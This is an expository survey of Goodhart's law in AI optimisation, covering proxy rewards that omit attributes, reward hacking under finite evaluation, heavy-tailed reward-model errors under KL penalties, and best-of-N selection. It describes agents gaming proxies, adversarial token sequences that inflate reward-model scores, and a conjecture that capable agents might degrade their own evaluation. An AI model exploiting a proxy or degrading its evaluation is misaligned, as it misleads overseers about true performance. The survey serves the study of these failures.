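| −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂) | −0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | −2 to −2.01 |
| s₁ + s₂ | none | s₁ grows for ever | 0 throughout |

In the third row, the furniture is so sturdy that scrubbing can hardly damage it, and the owner's net loss is only 0.01. In the last row, the owner is always willing to trade one unit of furniture for one unit of cleanliness, so the robot's trades leave the owner no worse off as long as it wastes nothing. Compactness fails here because the states worth exactly 0 form a line that extends to infinity.

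Compactness usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in utility per unit of resource spent on it. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute and the cost of another unit never approaches zero. The exponential utility meets the sensitivity condition, but the linear one does not.

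The paper describes the robot's states as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", but this holds only if the attributes have no minimum values. Because utility U rises with every attribute, no feasible state can be worse than one in which every attribute is at its minimum. The theorem proves severe harm where an omitted attribute can fall catastrophically far, and the designer needs separate evidence about whether it can.

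In their own illustration, omitting attributes does net harm, but the loss is limited. A recommender system's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best feasible state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. Negative values use up as much of the allowance as positive ones, so maximising the proxy does not push an omitted attribute below zero. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, its maximum sets those two to about 7.1 and the others to 0, for a true total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that true utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

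Theorem 2 also concerns only the end of the process. Suppose the house starts at (−2, 0), dirtier than it needs to be, with utility U = −8.4. The robot can first clean it without touching the furniture, which raises U to −2. U then declines, but the owner does not become worse off than at the start until s₁ passes 2.1.

### Shortfall or net harm?

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy compactness. If u is that limit, every state with C(s) ≤ 0 qualifies, and those states stretch to infinity. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees nothing about people whose utility has a lower limit, although a poor proxy can clearly hurt them too. Even when compactness holds, a high floor can prevent any harm.

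In Neth's example, we care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Both are at least 0, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x and y at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. This is worse than starting from (3, 3), which has a total of 6, but about 0.25 better than starting from (2, 2), which has a total of 4. The proxy, the true objective and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether the optimisation did net harm depends only on the starting point.

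Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness, and they correspond to two of the five strengths. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that maximises true utility keeps some omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the optimiser then cannot reach any of the best states, so there is a shortfall. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then causes net harm. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

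Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion, since Theorem 1 already puts the omitted attribute at its floor. But someone who knows the domain can check it. The owner of the cleaning robot would ask whether a spotless house with ruined furniture is worse than the house as it is today. Neither condition implies severe harm or establishes how soon the harm begins.

An objective that includes every attribute can still lead to harm. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with all the same attributes as the true utility but trade them off differently. Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that when the feasible states are bounded, at least one such proxy leads to a true utility of η or below if and only if some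 state on the frontier has a true utility that low. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under one such proxy, the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

A small error in the cleaning robot's proxy can cause a large loss even when the proxy includes everything the owner cares about. Suppose neither s₁ nor s₂ can fall below −3 and the proxy is 1.01s₁ + s₂, which overweights cleanliness by 1 per cent. Its maximum is at (3, −3), where U is −20.1. The same 1 per cent error in a proxy with the right curvature, −1.01exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂), moves the robot only to s₁ = 0.005, and the loss is negligible. The first proxy is dangerous because it lacks diminishing returns. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist and don't estimate how likely training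 is to produce one. Theorem 2, by contrast, covers every incomplete proxy, while *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns how much information about the true objective a proxy must carry.

### Holding attributes fixed and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, assuming compactness, a smooth concave utility and a smooth convex constraint. One is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. The proxy then equals the true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Starting from the dirty house at (−2, 0), the robot cleans until it reaches (0, 0) and stops.

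This remedy requires the robot to avoid affecting a set of attributes that nobody has listed. It also forbids trades that would benefit the owner. If the house starts at (−2, 2), filthy but with immaculate furniture, its utility is about −7.5. The owner would accept some wear on the furniture for a cleaner house, but a robot that may not touch the furniture can do nothing.

The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. On its own this guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute for a minute gain in a measured one before the human can react, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee needs three further assumptions:

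- The robot is efficient, which means that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one.
- It moves slowly enough that the state changes little between updates.
- The attributes differ in sensitivity, and the human puts the most sensitive ones in the proxy.

Under these assumptions, improving the proxy also improves true utility near the current state. At (−2, 2), true utility's sensitivity to cleanliness is about 7.4 and its sensitivity to the furniture is about 0.14, so the owner rewards cleanliness. True utility rises until the robot reaches (0, 0), where the two sensitivities are equal and the owner should switch it off. If the owner reacts late and the robot reaches (2, −2), the whole gain is lost.

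The two remedies also work together. At each update, the human puts only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds all the others fixed. The process then converges to the best feasible state without the human ever writing down the complete utility function. However, the human must know which attributes matter most at each moment, including those that are hard to measure, and the robot must not interfere with the updates.

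### Does finite evaluation make gaming inevitable?

Wang and Huang apply the economists' model to AI systems and base their description of reward hacking as a structural equilibrium on it. Their first four axioms are that output quality has N ≥ 2 dimensions, that the evaluation has only K < N dimensions, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that effort is finite. They later add a fifth axiom about tools.

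The main proof also depends on an assumption about what the agent maximises. The principal, for whom the agent works, gives dimension i the true weight wᵢ. The agent gives it the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, where rᵢ is its positive weight in the evaluation, and only (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation does not. The number λ, strictly between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by true goals it has internalised. Proposition 1 then establishes that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension, and that the total value is below the best possible.

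This conclusion means that the outcome falls short of the best possible one, but the shortfall may be small. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, each with a true weight of 1, where effort e produces quality √e and total effort is 1. The evaluation covers only the first task, with weight 1, and λ is 0.5, so the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. The agent maximises √e₁ + 0.5√e₂ by spending 0.8 on the first task and 0.2 on the second, which gives a true value of √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342. The best possible split is even and gives 2√0.5 = 1.414. The agent falls 5 per cent short of that but does far better than an idle agent, which produces 0. In this model, quality is never negative and every dimension has a positive weight, so an agent's work can't leave the principal worse off than having no agent.

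Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents acquire tools. Their fifth axiom is that T tools create at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 quality dimensions, where α is the share of tool pairs that meaningfully interact. If all pairs interact and there are no further dimensions, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 1,000 tools create about 500,000. With a budget of ten checks per tool, and one check per dimension, evaluators can cover every dimension for 10 tools but only 2 per cent of them for 1,000. By Proposition 2, coverage tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang defend this budget assumption by arguing that adding a tool takes little effort, while testing it with every existing tool takes more each time. This is plausible for engineering budgets, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

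They also conclude that the distortion grows as coverage shrinks, and cite Proposition 1 for this. But Proposition 1 contains no such result, and the worked example contradicts it. If the evaluation covers a share x of many equally important tasks and the other numbers stay the same, the agent achieves

(1 + x) / √(1 + 3x)

of the best possible value. The shortfall is 5 per cent when x is one half, reaches a maximum of 5.7 per cent when x is one third, and drops to 0.5 per cent when x is 0.01. With almost nothing measured, nearly all of the agent's weights are the same fraction of the true ones, so it divides its effort almost correctly. The bleak conclusion would hold for an agent that cared only about its score. With λ = 1, the agent achieves √x of the best value, which is 10 per cent at x = 0.01. Wang and Huang's model excludes that agent by requiring λ to be below 1.

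The finite-evaluation axiom does not by itself rule out an evaluator that captures the true objective. In the model, the true objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluator that reported this number would have K = 1 and would satisfy the axiom for any N ≥ 2. An agent that maximised it would do exactly what the principal wants.

Wang and Huang consider a similar objection, that one reward model could judge an agent's entire run. They reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. But if the score equals the true objective, small changes in the other directions make no difference to the principal. Proposition 1 avoids this case by assuming weights that treat the evaluation as a list of separately measured qualities and give no credit for unmeasured ones. The proof needs this assumption about which errors the evaluator makes,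 and counting dimensions is not enough to replace it. The assumption may well describe many real evaluators, but that is an empirical question.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to degrade the evaluation itself, so making an agent more capable could leave the principal worse off. They give only a partial analysis of this.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

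Adding something to an objective can also make the outcome worse. Rewards for progress towards a goal often speed up learning, and people who judge an AI system's behaviour tend to approve of promising steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight reward for the means to a goal can lead to a bad outcome.

Their example has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. At each step, an agent trying to leave the waiting state reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε. It can then stay there or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. The best policy is to always move on, for an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, or about 9.8 when ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000.

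Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 20. An agent that stays on the stepping stone forever collects 20 per step, while one that keeps returning to the goal averages only about 10, because it spends 98 per cent of its time waiting. The optimiser therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can achieve. Remaining in the waiting state would have given 0.

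Marklund and colleagues define this kind of error generally. A state's value, V, is how much better than average the agent can expect to do from that state onward under the best policy. A proxy conflates reward and value if, up to shifting and rescaling, it equals (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward and β is above 0. In the example, the stepping stone has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. A β of just 0.02 raises its proxy reward from −1 to about 18.6, which is enough to trap the agent. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the optimal policy under the proxy has an average true reward of −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

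A common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce the same error. It assumes that people choose between short stretches of behaviour according to the rewards already earned, but people also consider where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if people judge future value correctly and the method has unlimited data from one-step comparisons that link all the states. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then stays on the stepping stone whenever M is above about 1.01.

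They call the result severe misalignment because nothing worse is possible in that environment. Compared with waiting, the loss is 1 per step. That is net harm, but whether it is severe depends on how bad the stepping stone is for the people concerned. The shortfall, by contrast, grows without limit as M grows.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some states with low reward but high value are easy to revisit. An earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge fits that description. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ended the game. Its learned reward function favoured the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

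## Does selecting ever harder on a flawed measure always stop helping?

The proxies in the last section were wrong in a systematic way, because they left something out or rewarded the means along with the end. A proxy can also be a noisy estimate of the right thing. Suppose someone asks a language model the same question many times and keeps the answers that a reward model scores highest, a reward model being a network that learns from human judgements to predict how good an answer is. Each answer then has a proxy score

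M = G + X

where G, the goal, is the answer's worth under the true objective, and X is the reward model's error.

Optimisation here means keeping only the cases whose score exceeds a threshold m, then raising m and measuring the average value of the goal among the remaining cases. This definition ignores how an optimiser searches, so it applies to hiring as much as to training neural networks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied it mainly for errors that are independent of the goal. Their work and later papers show that raising m can improve the average indefinitely, stop improving it, or reverse earlier gains, depending on how common extreme errors are and whether the errors are related to the goal.

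### Normal errors

Suppose the goal G and the error X are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They contribute equally to a high score, on average, so the expected goal is half the score. Cases that score 2 have an average goal of 1, and cases that score 10 have an average goal of 5. Selecting harder never stops helping, because the expected goal grows without limit as the threshold rises.

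The correlation between score and goal nevertheless approaches zero as the threshold rises. It is 0.71 across all cases, about 0.13 among those that score above 10, and roughly √2/m among those above a high threshold m. Nearly all the selected cases score just above the threshold, so their scores hardly differ, while their goal values still vary about as much as before. This is the benign case in Majka and El-Mhamdi's classification.

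The correlation can also weaken extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's estimate implies that the proxy remains informative until someone selects more strictly than about one in 5 × 10²¹ cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal case to errors that are correlated with the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately

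m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, so selection keeps helping as long as the two were positively correlated before selection. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25 and the goal falls without limit, but nobody would choose that proxy after checking it on ordinary cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such proxies by requiring the goal to vary more than the error.

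### Light and heavy tails

A distribution's tail is the probability P(X > t) that X exceeds a large value t. If the tail is exponential, e^(−t), each further unit of t divides the probability by about 2.7. With a power-law tail such as 1/t², going from 1,000 to 1,001 barely changes the probability. Errors that exceed 1,000 therefore average about 1,001 if the tail is exponential and about 2,000 if it is 1/t².

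A tail is heavy if it eventually lies above every exponential curve, however slowly that curve declines. Formally, e^(at) × P(X > t) must grow without limit as t increases, for every a above 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal, exponential and bounded distributions are light-tailed.

Two answers can both score 1,000 when one has a goal of 1 and an error of 999, and the other has a goal of 0 and an error of 1,000. If errors are normal with variance 1, the smaller error is overwhelmingly more likely, so a very high score is strong evidence of a high goal. If errors are exponential, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely, however high the score. If errors have a 1/t² tail, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is almost no evidence about the goal.

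Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a random choice gives 0.5 on average. If the error is exponential with mean 1, the expected goal rises to 0.58 as the threshold increases to 1, then stays there. If the error's mean is 0.1, the expected goal levels off at 0.90. But if the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)², the expected goal climbs to 0.86 when the threshold is slightly above 1, then drops to 0.61 at a threshold of 2 and 0.52 at 10. It approaches 0.5 as the threshold keeps rising, so selecting eventually does no better than a random choice.

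El-Mhamdi and Hoang found both the plateau and the rise and fall. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any bounded goal with independent errors. As selection gets ever harder, the goal approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, levels off if their tail is exponential, and returns to its unselected average if their tail is heavy.

This settles a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. For log-normal errors, their numerical calculations suggested that the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. The log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed, so any second rise cannot last.

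With power-law errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers turns negative for a while. An answer with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a higher minimum also exceed it by more. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to the worse of the answers that pass. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this "strong" Goodhart, but Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve that word for a goal that falls to its minimum. Here the average goal value never falls below that of a random choice, so selecting harder does net harm only to someone who was already selecting moderately.

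El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide to when harder selection starts to harm the goal. With power-law errors, this can happen once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is the top 48 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide puts the harm too early when the goal is heavy-tailed too. In one such calculation, with the ratio at 1/256, the goal began to suffer only when selection reached about one case in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, harder selection never becomes harmful, because the most extreme scores then nearly always belong to cases that are extreme on the goal itself.

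### What a KL penalty limits

Developers who train language models on a reward model know that its scores become unreliable far from ordinary text. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a multiple, β, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P is the new policy's distribution over responses and Q is the reference policy's. The divergence is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as P favours responses that are rare under Q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Keeping the KL divergence small is meant to limit how much the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

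Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this hope fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy, so that one response in a million scores above 1,000. A new policy raises that share to one in a hundred and otherwise leaves the mix of responses alone. Responses above 1,000 score 2,000 on average, so the change adds about 20 to the mean. The divergence is

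0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

With an exponential tail, the reference policy produces a value above 1,000 with probability e^(−1000). Raising that probability to one in a hundred adds about 10 to the mean and requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference policy.

For the power law, each unit added to the mean score takes fewer nats as the threshold rises. Raising the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹² to one in a thousand adds about 2,000 to the mean and takes only 0.02 nats. For the exponential tail, each added unit still takes about one nat, even at a high threshold.

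The paper's first three theorems generalise this without requiring the error to be independent of the goal. Any heavy-tailed distribution has another distribution arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence whose mean is as high as one likes (Theorem 1). For light-tailed distributions, a small divergence allows only a small gain in the mean (Theorem 2). Theorem 3 extends the first result to policies like language models, where each step adds a known token (a word or part of one) and the reward depends only on the finished text. So if the proxy is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, some policies with almost no KL divergence from the original policy earn an enormous proxy reward while gaining almost nothing on the goal.

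Theorems 4 to 6 do require independence. According to Theorem 4, if goal and error are both light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, the goal grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. This happens because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/β). Since M = G + X, this factor is the product of e^(G/β) and e^(X/β). If G and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the goal, which moves upwards just as it would under a perfect proxy.

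The last two theorems replace the penalty with selection above a threshold. Theorem 5 assumes heavy-tailed errors of a regular kind and a goal with a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal returns to its average without selection. Theorem 6 assumes that the tail of the errors falls faster than any exponential and that the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit. The expected value of the goal then grows without bound as the threshold rises.

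The term "Catastrophic Goodhart" in the paper's title means that the optimised policy is no better than the reference policy, which is a shortfall on the scale used here. The theorems do not show that the optimised policy is worse, but a small KL divergence does not rule that out. If ruinous outcomes are themselves heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 also applies to them, and a policy very close to the reference policy can have a far worse expected result.

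Theorems 1 and 3 also show only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the proxy and the divergence both grow without limit, in which case the goal might still improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. A model that exploits the reward model on a small share of its responses can make those exploits more extreme with little increase in KL divergence, and it can free up more of the permitted divergence by giving up quality elsewhere. They argue this informally and do not prove it.

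Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect by making a reward heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which stretches the extremes but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. They then trained a small language model on the stretched reward with a KL penalty. A stronger reward model not used in training gave the responses higher scores at first and then much lower ones, while the proxy reward mostly kept rising. The stretching would not have affected selecting the best of several responses, which depends only on the ranking, but training under a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are.

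Kwa and colleagues write that capping the reward, or compressing its extremes to make it light-tailed, prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they point out that the true objective may be heavy-tailed too. For example, an agent that trades shares should account for rare, enormous gains and losses, and a capped reward would teach it to ignore them. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the KL divergence with a stricter penalty on rare responses.

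### Errors that depend on the goal

The reassuring results rely heavily on the error being independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which the goal is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 if the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. All the tails are light, and the error averages zero at every value of the goal. But very high scores come almost entirely from cases where the goal is between −1 and 1, so the goal no longer grows without limit as selection gets harder.

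The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because within the noisy range a higher goal value needs a smaller, and much likelier, error to reach the same score. The example therefore shows a shortfall, but selection still beats a random choice. If the noisy range instead runs from −2 to −1, the limit is −1, which is below the average of 0 from a random choice, so selection can do net harm even without heavy tails.

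Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for bounded goals. If the errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on the value of the goal, ever harder selection leads to whichever value has the widest spread of errors, so it finds bad answers when those are the hardest to score. In their simulations, a proxy that ranked about 83 per cent of pairs correctly could still fail in this way.

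The damage can also be unlimited. In Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper, the goal has no lower limit, and the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal. Only the error's tail changes, becoming heavier as the goal gets worse. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. A designer who checked the error's mean and variance at each value of the goal would see nothing wrong.

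They also simulated a recommender system that wrongly assumes its content is not very addictive. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the system's estimate of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the setting with the highest estimate had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting had 56,539. The high correlation did not prevent a poor choice here, but the simulation is too simple to show that real recommenders behave this way.

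In Majka and El-Mhamdi's dependent example, the goal is exponential, with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error has a power-law tail. The two are linked so that large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to 0. Harder selection then drives the expected goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of the usual warning about heavy tails. At a threshold of 100, the expected goal is about 0.0001 if the error's tail is 1/x², and about 0.00000001 if it is 1/x⁴. With the lighter tail, an error near 100 hardly ever happens unless the goal is extremely low.

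The cases so far cover all four of the outcomes that Majka and El-Mhamdi define:

| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection gets harder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Independent, power law with a lighter tail | Grows without limit, and the proxy stays informative | None |
| Normal | Independent, normal | Grows without limit, but the correlation among top scorers vanishes | Benign |
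| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Independent, exponential | Levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Independent, power law | Rises, then returns to 0.5 | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where the goal is lowest | Falls to 0, its minimum | Strong |

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

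Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts. It was so improbable that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward, whereas Theorem 1 describes enormous gains for a small KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

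In published experiments, optimising a reward model eventually lowers the true score. According to these findings, light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal should not have that effect, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the goal.

Measurements from 2026 support this. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six leading open reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. Even if both sets of scores are normal, the top score among many answers will then eventually belong to a wrong one. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at about

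n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

answers, where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it takes only about 7. Far beyond n*, the chosen answer is almost always wrong, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

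Selecting by score can do net harm, but in tests by Gui and colleagues this was rare and confined to one code-generation task. They tried 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, choosing among up to 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers contained a smaller share of correct ones than the whole pool. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when choosing between two answers and was 6 percentage points lower with 32. With three others, choosing by score was worse than choosing at random even with only two answers, and lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 points.

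The tail of a reward model's scores can also change during optimisation. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a model to attack one of them by searching for token sequences with abnormally high scores, and these sequences can be complete nonsense. The scores developed a heavier upper tail under a KL penalty. The attacked reward model's scores kept rising, while those of an independent evaluator rose and then fell. Someone who measures the tail before optimisation may therefore be measuring the wrong distribution.

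Tails are also difficult to measure. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the toxicity scores that an automatic classifier gave to language models' outputs. The scores seemed strongly heavy-tailed, but only because they were confined between 0 and 1. When Zhou transformed them to an unbounded scale, the tails were light. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000 prompts.

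Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in this way. The same caution applies to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which proposes estimating the tail separately for each prompt from the sampled answers. Using only the few highest scores makes the estimate noisy, while using more brings in scores that don't belong to the tail.

Improvement throughout a finite range of tests does not prove that selecting harder will always help. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, one heavy-tailed error distribution gave steady improvement up to 512 candidates, although they proved that the gains eventually disappear. The best of n candidates usually comes from about the top 1/n of the distribution, so a flaw confined to the top millionth has almost no effect until the selection is among roughly a million candidates.

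## How often do optimisers find the flaws that the theorems allow?

The theorems so far mostly prove that bad policies exist, or describe what happens when selection becomes extreme. Only experiments can settle whether real optimisers reach those policies. In small artificial environments, researchers know the true reward and can track it throughout the optimisation. They have no such record for commercial language models, so they count the runs in which a model cheats.

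### A rise and fall in one case out of five

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true return rises and then falls as an optimiser pushes harder on a proxy. They used four types of environment:

- grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with an exit in two of the corners
- grids with a cliff along the bottom, where any move beside the edge carries a 50 per cent risk of falling
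- environments with up to 512 states and random transitions between them
- branching trees in which half of the final branches lead back to the root.

For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, R₀ and R₁, and set a random share of the entries to zero. R₀ served as the true reward. The proxies were blends of the two,

R(t) = (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁

with ten values of t between 0 and 1. A proxy with a small t is nearly correct, while at t = 1 it is simply the other random draw.

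The experiments varied optimisation pressure in two ways. One method gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly and gradually shrinks the bonus, so that the policy moves from nearly random to one that maximises the proxy. The other makes the agent favour higher-scoring actions more and more strongly. The two methods gave similar results.

The true return ended below an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points, so the decline was common but did not happen in most cases. The percentage depends on the mixture of proxies in the experiment, and nobody knows how closely that mixture resembles the proxies designers write.

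The 19.3 per cent includes drops of any size. In follow-up runs on random environments, the average drop was usually only 1 or 2 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible returns. Even after a drop, the final policy may still be better than the one the agent started with. The experiment therefore measures how often full optimisation does worse than stopping earlier would have, not how often it does net harm.

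Proxies further from the true reward led to larger and earlier drops. Agents that discounted future rewards more heavily had slightly smaller drops. The number of states in the environment had no detectable effect.

### Why the true return turns downwards

Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. The policies, plotted by their visit counts, fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the deterministic policies. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route up the proxy first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it hits a face of the polytope, it has to slide along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. The true return can start to fall when the optimiser changes direction.

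Suppose a robot decides once what to do about a dirty kitchen. The owner prefers soap to bleach, but the proxy measures shine, so bleach scores slightly higher.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the kitchen dirty | 0 | 0 |
| Clean it with soap | 5 | 4 |
| Clean it with bleach | 4 | 5 |

The robot makes only one choice, so its visit counts are the three action probabilities, and the possible policies form a triangle. The robot starts at the centre, taking each action with probability 1/3, for a true return of 3. Following the steepest increase in the proxy makes both kinds of cleaning more likely, until the robot never leaves the kitchen dirty and uses soap with probability 4/9 and bleach with probability 5/9. Its true return is then 4.44, but it has reached an edge of the triangle, where the only way to raise the proxy further is to replace soap with bleach. This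 lowers the true return to 4 by the time the robot always uses bleach.

The angle between two rewards determines whether such a fall is possible. Before measuring it, Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of a reward that doesn't affect how policies are ranked, which in this example is the average of the three entries. The proxy becomes (−3, 1, 2) and the true reward (−3, 2, 1), with an angle of 21.8° between them. If the angle were zero, the rewards would be equivalent. At any angle below 90°, the first straight stretch raises the true return.

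After the turn, the true return can fall only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. In the kitchen example the second angle is 10.9°, so the true return would not have fallen for any true reward within 10.9° of the proxy. Smaller angles between the true reward and the proxy are therefore safer. Each later turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows as optimisation continues. Real training algorithms follow the steepest route only roughly, though Karwowski and colleagues expect most to come close.

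### When to stop, and what stopping costs

A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can work out when to stop. The rule is to stop at policy πᵢ if the step to the next policy would satisfy

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖F(πᵢ₊₁) − F(πᵢ)‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R₁‖

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance travelled, where F is a policy's list of visit counts. On the right, ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward after the removal described above.

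Geometrically, the optimiser stops when its path would make an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy. Until then, the path is within 90° of every reward that lies within θ of the proxy, so none of those rewards can fall. For the kitchen robot with θ = 21.8°, the right-hand side is 0.371 × 3.74 = 1.39. The robot follows the first stretch, which gains 3.74 per unit of distance, but stops at the edge because the second would gain only 0.71. Its true return there is 4.44.

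If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the policy at this stopping point also has the best worst-case true return on the path. If the gain does sometimes increase, the rule may stop too early but never too late. The paper states the underlying theorem for angles up to 180°, but the theorem holds only up to 90°. At larger angles, some possible true reward falls from the first step.

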